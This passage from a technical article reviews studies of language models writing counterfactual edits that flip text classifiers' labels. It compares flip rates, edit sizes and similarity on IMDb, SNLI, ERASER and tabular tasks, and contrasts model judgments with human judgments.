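By these ratings, Llama 2 wrote about as well as the people did. But it changed about 53 words in a 230-word review, compared with 32 for the experts, and flipped fewer labels. The extra changes evidently weren't the ones required to change the classifier's prediction.

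The flip rates depend mainly on access to the classifier. MiCE and the relaxed-token method could use it while editing, and both flipped at least 97% of the labels. Llama 2, CREST (which fills in blanks as MiCE does) and the human editors couldn't use it while editing, and none flipped more than 84%. The quality ratings are less certain, because Mistral 7B may be biased towards text written by other language models and, like perplexity, may miss an isolated contradiction.

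### Returning failed edits to the model

An editor that can't see inside the classifier can still learn whether its edit worked. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built iFlip around this idea:

1. A language model receives the text, its current label and the target label, and writes an edit with as few changes as possible.
2. The explained classifier labels the edit. If it assigns the target label, iFlip stops.
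3. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed edit together with feedback and tries again, up to five times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or written advice. For written advice, the language model analyses its failed edit and suggests improvements, then follows them.

Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with one-prompt FIZLE, using three language models as editors and BERT as the explained classifier. They used IMDb reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. An SNLI classifier decides whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Each cell gives the flip rate for FIZLE and then for iFlip with written advice:

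| Editor | IMDb reviews | SNLI, editing the premise | SNLI, editing the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 58.5% / 98.4% | 30.5% / 63.8% | 40.4% / 77.0% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 68.4% / 98.0% | 45.4% / 59.6% | 52.4% / 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 92.4% / 99.6% | 40.2% / 56.6% | 53.4% / 68.0% |

Length is not the only source of difficulty. SNLI texts are only a sentence or two long, yet they were much harder to flip than whole film reviews.

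An editor can change a text's meaning correctly and still fail to flip the classifier's label. In one of iFlip's failures, the premise describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis is "The girl is outside." The target label was contradiction, so the editor moved the girl indoors. Any reader would see a contradiction, but BERT still labelled the pair neutral. When a later version had her "indoors riding a pink scooter", BERT labelled the pair entailment. Sentiment classifiers seem to mislabel correct edits less often, which makes a long review easier to flip than its length suggests.

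#### How much the feedback helps

Repeated attempts explain little of iFlip's success on IMDb. It used an average of 0.13 extra rounds with OLMo 2, 0.05 with Qwen3 and 0.01 with Llama 3.3. Even with OLMo 2, well over 80% of the reviews must have flipped on the first attempt, compared with 58.5% for FIZLE. The difference probably comes mainly from the first prompt, which includes a hint about the task.

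The content of the feedback hardly mattered either. With OLMo 2, the IMDb flip rate was 96.4% when the model tried again without feedback, 96.8% when it received the words that mattered most to the classifier according to SHAP, a standard method for scoring words, and 97.0% when it received the words that mattered least. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the words they receive.

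A second attempt is useful only if the first has a substantial chance of failing. Feedback helped more with SNLI premises, where confidence scores raised OLMo 2's flip rate from 50.8% to 66.0%.

#### What happens to the size of the edit

For reviews longer than 512 tokens, Wang and colleagues had BERT label overlapping windows and used the majority label, which suggests that they used complete reviews. A 1,000-token review would have three windows, so its label could flip even if BERT still labeled one of them negative.

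Their only measure of edit size was embedding similarity, which doesn't show how many words changed. On IMDb, with written advice, similarity averaged between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 means the embeddings of the two texts point in the same direction.

Another experiment, by Wang and colleagues, gives some idea of the conflict between edit size and validity. When they asked Qwen3 for less aggressive advice, the IMDb flip rate fell from 98.0% to 94.5%, while similarity rose only from 0.878 to 0.882. They conclude that longer texts often need stronger edits, although the effect was small.

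In the second, iFlip continued after the label had flipped. Its published prompt for this case instructs the model to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the new label. With OLMo 2 and confidence feedback, the flip rate on IMDb fell from 96.4% to 67.7%, and the final texts were less similar to the originals, at 0.77 instead of 0.81.

### When the model explains its own label

iFlip uses one model to edit and another to classify. For a self-generated counterfactual, a single language model does both, so it might be expected to know what would change its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this on ERASER's long film reviews. Each model labelled a review, edited it to reverse the label, and then labelled the edited version.

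They tried several ways of asking for the edit. The baseline prompt stated the original label and asked for minimal changes. Another approach first asked the model which words had caused the label, then told it to change only a minimal set of those words. In the table, the result for the baseline prompt comes before the result for naming key words first:

| Model | Labels flipped | Text changed | Edits inside human-marked evidence |
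|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% / 4% | 50% / 17% | 33% / 30% |
| Llama 3B | 44% / 46% | 25% / 31% | 40% / 45% |
| Llama 8B | 80% / 94% | 30% / 14% | 36% / 46% |
| Llama 70B | 82% / 89% | 12% / 8% | 44% / 58% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% / 12% | 39% / 21% | 29% / 31% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% / 29% | 20% / 33% | 35% / 42% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% / 81% | 27% / 23% | 33% / 41% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% / 74% | 20% / 18% | 40% / 45% |
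| Qwen 32B | 92% / 82% | 26% / 10% | 43% / 60% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% / 83% | 22% / 11% | 54% / 60% |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Across the study's two tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Both model families date from 2024, so the strongest current models may do better.

The smallest Llama model changed half the text but flipped almost no labels. Its edits may have been poor, but it may also be a poor classifier. A model that classifies nearly every review as positive will rarely change the label, whatever the edit.

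Kalyvas and colleagues also tested the models on a yes-or-no version of SNLI. With the baseline prompt, Qwen 72B flipped 94% of labels on both SNLI and film reviews, while Llama 70B flipped 87% on SNLI and 82% on film reviews. These results don't show the large gap between reviews and sentence pairs seen in iFlip's results, perhaps because these models didn't have to predict BERT's mistakes. Using two labels instead of three may also contribute.

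#### Naming the important words first

On film reviews, naming key words made edits smaller for eight of the ten models, while the flip rate rose for six and fell for four. Kalyvas and colleagues' conclusion that naming key words makes edits smaller and more like human judgments of the evidence, but less effective, is therefore only partly right for these reviews. It fits the three largest Qwen models best. Qwen 32B's edits shrank from 26% of the text to 10%, and its flip rate fell by ten points. Llama 70B, by contrast, made smaller edits and flipped more labels.

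For seven of the ten models, naming key words gave a lower flip rate than a third alternative, in which the model classifies and edits within the same conversation.

A word list can make an edit less effective because it limits the model to the listed words. The model can't easily identify which words determined its label, so the list may just contain words that sound important. If a long review expresses the same opinion in several places, anything missing from the list continues to support the old label.

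The restriction can also make the writing worse. In the example that accompanies the prompts, a review says a film was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". After naming four of these words, the model writes that the film was "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", which repeats "engage". The baseline version ends with "pleasantly surprising" and has no such repetition.

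#### Overlap with human evidence

The last column of the table is a precision score, which Kalyvas and colleagues compute from the passages that people marked in ERASER:

precision = edits inside marked passages / all edits

If 27 of a model's 50 edits fall inside marked passages, the score is 0.54, which is what Qwen 72B scored with the baseline prompt. Random edits would score about the same as the share of the text that people had marked. Carton and colleagues put this share at 11.3% for film reviews, so most of these models probably did much better than chance. Marking the evidence more thoroughly would raise the score expected by chance.

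A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate, because a model can edit the passages a person would choose even when its own label depends on something else. Naming key words raised the score for nine of the ten models, including the three whose flip rates fell by seven to eleven points.

#### Similar meaning, many changes

These results also help interpret iFlip's similarity scores. With the baseline prompt, Qwen 32B's edits had an average embedding similarity of 0.94, even though they changed 26% of the text. For Llama 70B, the figures were 0.97 and 12%. The two studies use different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but iFlip's scores of 0.82 to 0.90 are compatible with very large edits. Embeddings probably change little because the edited review is still about the same film, plot and actors.

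### Asking for the smallest edit

An edit of 22% might be close to the smallest one that flips the label, or it might be ten times too large. For a long review, nobody can test enough alternatives to find out. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using prediction tasks with few possible inputs:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations);
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations);
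- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

Each language model labelled every combination, which revealed the nearest input with the other label. The excess distance of a valid edit is

excess = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest valid input)

The distance d divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a house has 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and the model would change its answer if the area were 5,000 square feet. That change has a distance of 0.08. If the model instead suggests the largest house in the data, the distance is 0.75 and the excess is 0.67.

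Mayne and colleagues asked seven models for a counterfactual explanation. In a second kind of prompt, they asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction and defined how to measure distance.

| Prompt | Valid edits, income task | Smallest edit found, all tasks | Excess distance of o3's valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 |
| The smallest counterfactual | 36.3% | 14.9% | 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 |

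The first two columns of results are averages over the models, and the last gives the results for OpenAI's o3 on the three tasks in order. The models went far past the decision boundary when asked for any counterfactual, but usually stopped before reaching it when asked for the smallest one, which caused a large drop in validity. Neither 20 rewordings of each prompt nor three other distance measures removed this conflict between validity and minimality, at least for the model and task on which Mayne and colleagues tested them.

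#### Why the models miss the boundary

The failures don't come mainly from arithmetic, since o3 always picked the nearest of four houses in a separate test. They also don't come from an unstable decision boundary. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under every wording.

The models seem unable to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model and found no attempt to check whether an edit would change the model's own prediction. The model often reasoned about some external model instead. A six-step plan that told it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance grew slightly.

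Mayne and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with more features, and a review has hundreds of words. Yet Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes in their baseline prompt, and the largest models still flipped more than 80% of the labels. This is probably because "minimal" is much less strict for a review than for a table of numbers. An edit that reverses every opinion but keeps the plot summary can reasonably count as minimal, and it flips the label reliably because it goes well past the boundary.

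If so, asking a model for the smallest possible edit of a review might produce many more failures. The results for Qwen 32B and 72B are consistent with this, since their flip rates fell when their edits shrank, but the results for Llama 70B are not.

### Which model checks the label

A flip rate also depends on which model checks the edits. Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa to label the IMDb edits that iFlip had written for BERT. When iFlip used written advice, its flip rates fell from 98.0–99.6% with BERT to 92.2–94.2% with RoBERTa. The rate for FIZLE's edits by Llama 3.3 rose from 92.4% to 95.6%, higher than iFlip's. When iFlip used RoBERTa during editing, it flipped every label.

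iFlip stops as soon as one particular classifier changes its label, so some of its edits work only on that classifier. This isn't a fault in an explanation, but it means that a flip rate from another model can't establish whether the explanation is valid.

The choice matters even more when researchers want to know whether an edit changed the true label, as they do for training data. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared language models and trained classifiers with 90 human readers. The table gives the results for 45 edits per dataset, which Qwen2.5 14B wrote using a version of FIZLE that names key words first:

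| Texts | Flipped, according to seven models | Flipped, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 87–98% | 58% |
| News topics (AG News) | 27–71% | 84% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 58–91% | 100% |

With 45 edits, a human figure of 58% could be off by about 14 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap on film-review sentences. Readers also agreed with each other only moderately. Even so, models and people clearly responded to different things, and the direction of their disagreement changed with the task.

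One edited news item shows that a model can assign the target label to a text that doesn't make sense. The original reported a baseball game, and the target topic was business. In the edited version, the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and his team ended "a nine-game losing streak in the stock market". A DeepSeek model's reasoning mentioned the confusion in the text, but the model still classified it as business.

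For self-generated counterfactuals, the same model writes and checks the edit. This is the correct test of validity but a weak test of whether the text expresses the opposite opinion. Qwen2.5 14B classified 93% of its own edited film-review sentences as having the new sentiment, while people agreed for only 58%. A long review has more original text than these single sentences for an incomplete reversal to conflict with, and the problem can't be detected from the label alone.

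### Fluent rewriting and the size of the edit

Finding a valid edit of an IMDb review is now nearly a solved problem for a capable language model with access to the classifier. It was already close to solved in 2020, when MiCE flipped every label in its test by changing about 17% of the words. Newer editors don't need gradients or special training, and they seem better at keeping a review coherent. There is little sign that they make smaller edits, so the difficulty now is mostly in keeping the edit small, not in changing the label.

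Some of these changes are needed to keep the text consistent, since even the experts changed 14% of the words in Nguyen and colleagues' reviews. Llama 2 changed 23%, which is harder to justify because the extra changes did not improve the flip rate or cohesiveness.

Comparing the edits becomes impractical for longer reviews. If Qwen 72B changes 22% of the tokens in a 774-token ERASER review, which is its average, a reader would have to compare about 170 changed tokens. Naming key words first would reduce this to about 87, but the flip rate falls by 11 points.

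It isn't clear how much readers mind large edits. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate edits of ten news items, and iFlip scored 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE. iFlip's news edits were extensive, averaging only about 0.5 in similarity to the originals. However, many of FIZLE's news edits fail to change the label, which would lower their ratings regardless of size.

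As with MiCE's edits, a program could turn a fluent rewrite into a smaller explanation by undoing unnecessary changes, but here it would undo them one sentence at a time. If the rewrite keeps the sentences in order, a 37-sentence review takes at most 37 classifier calls. One search would then produce both a small edit for testing the classifier and a coherent rewrite for someone interested in the review.
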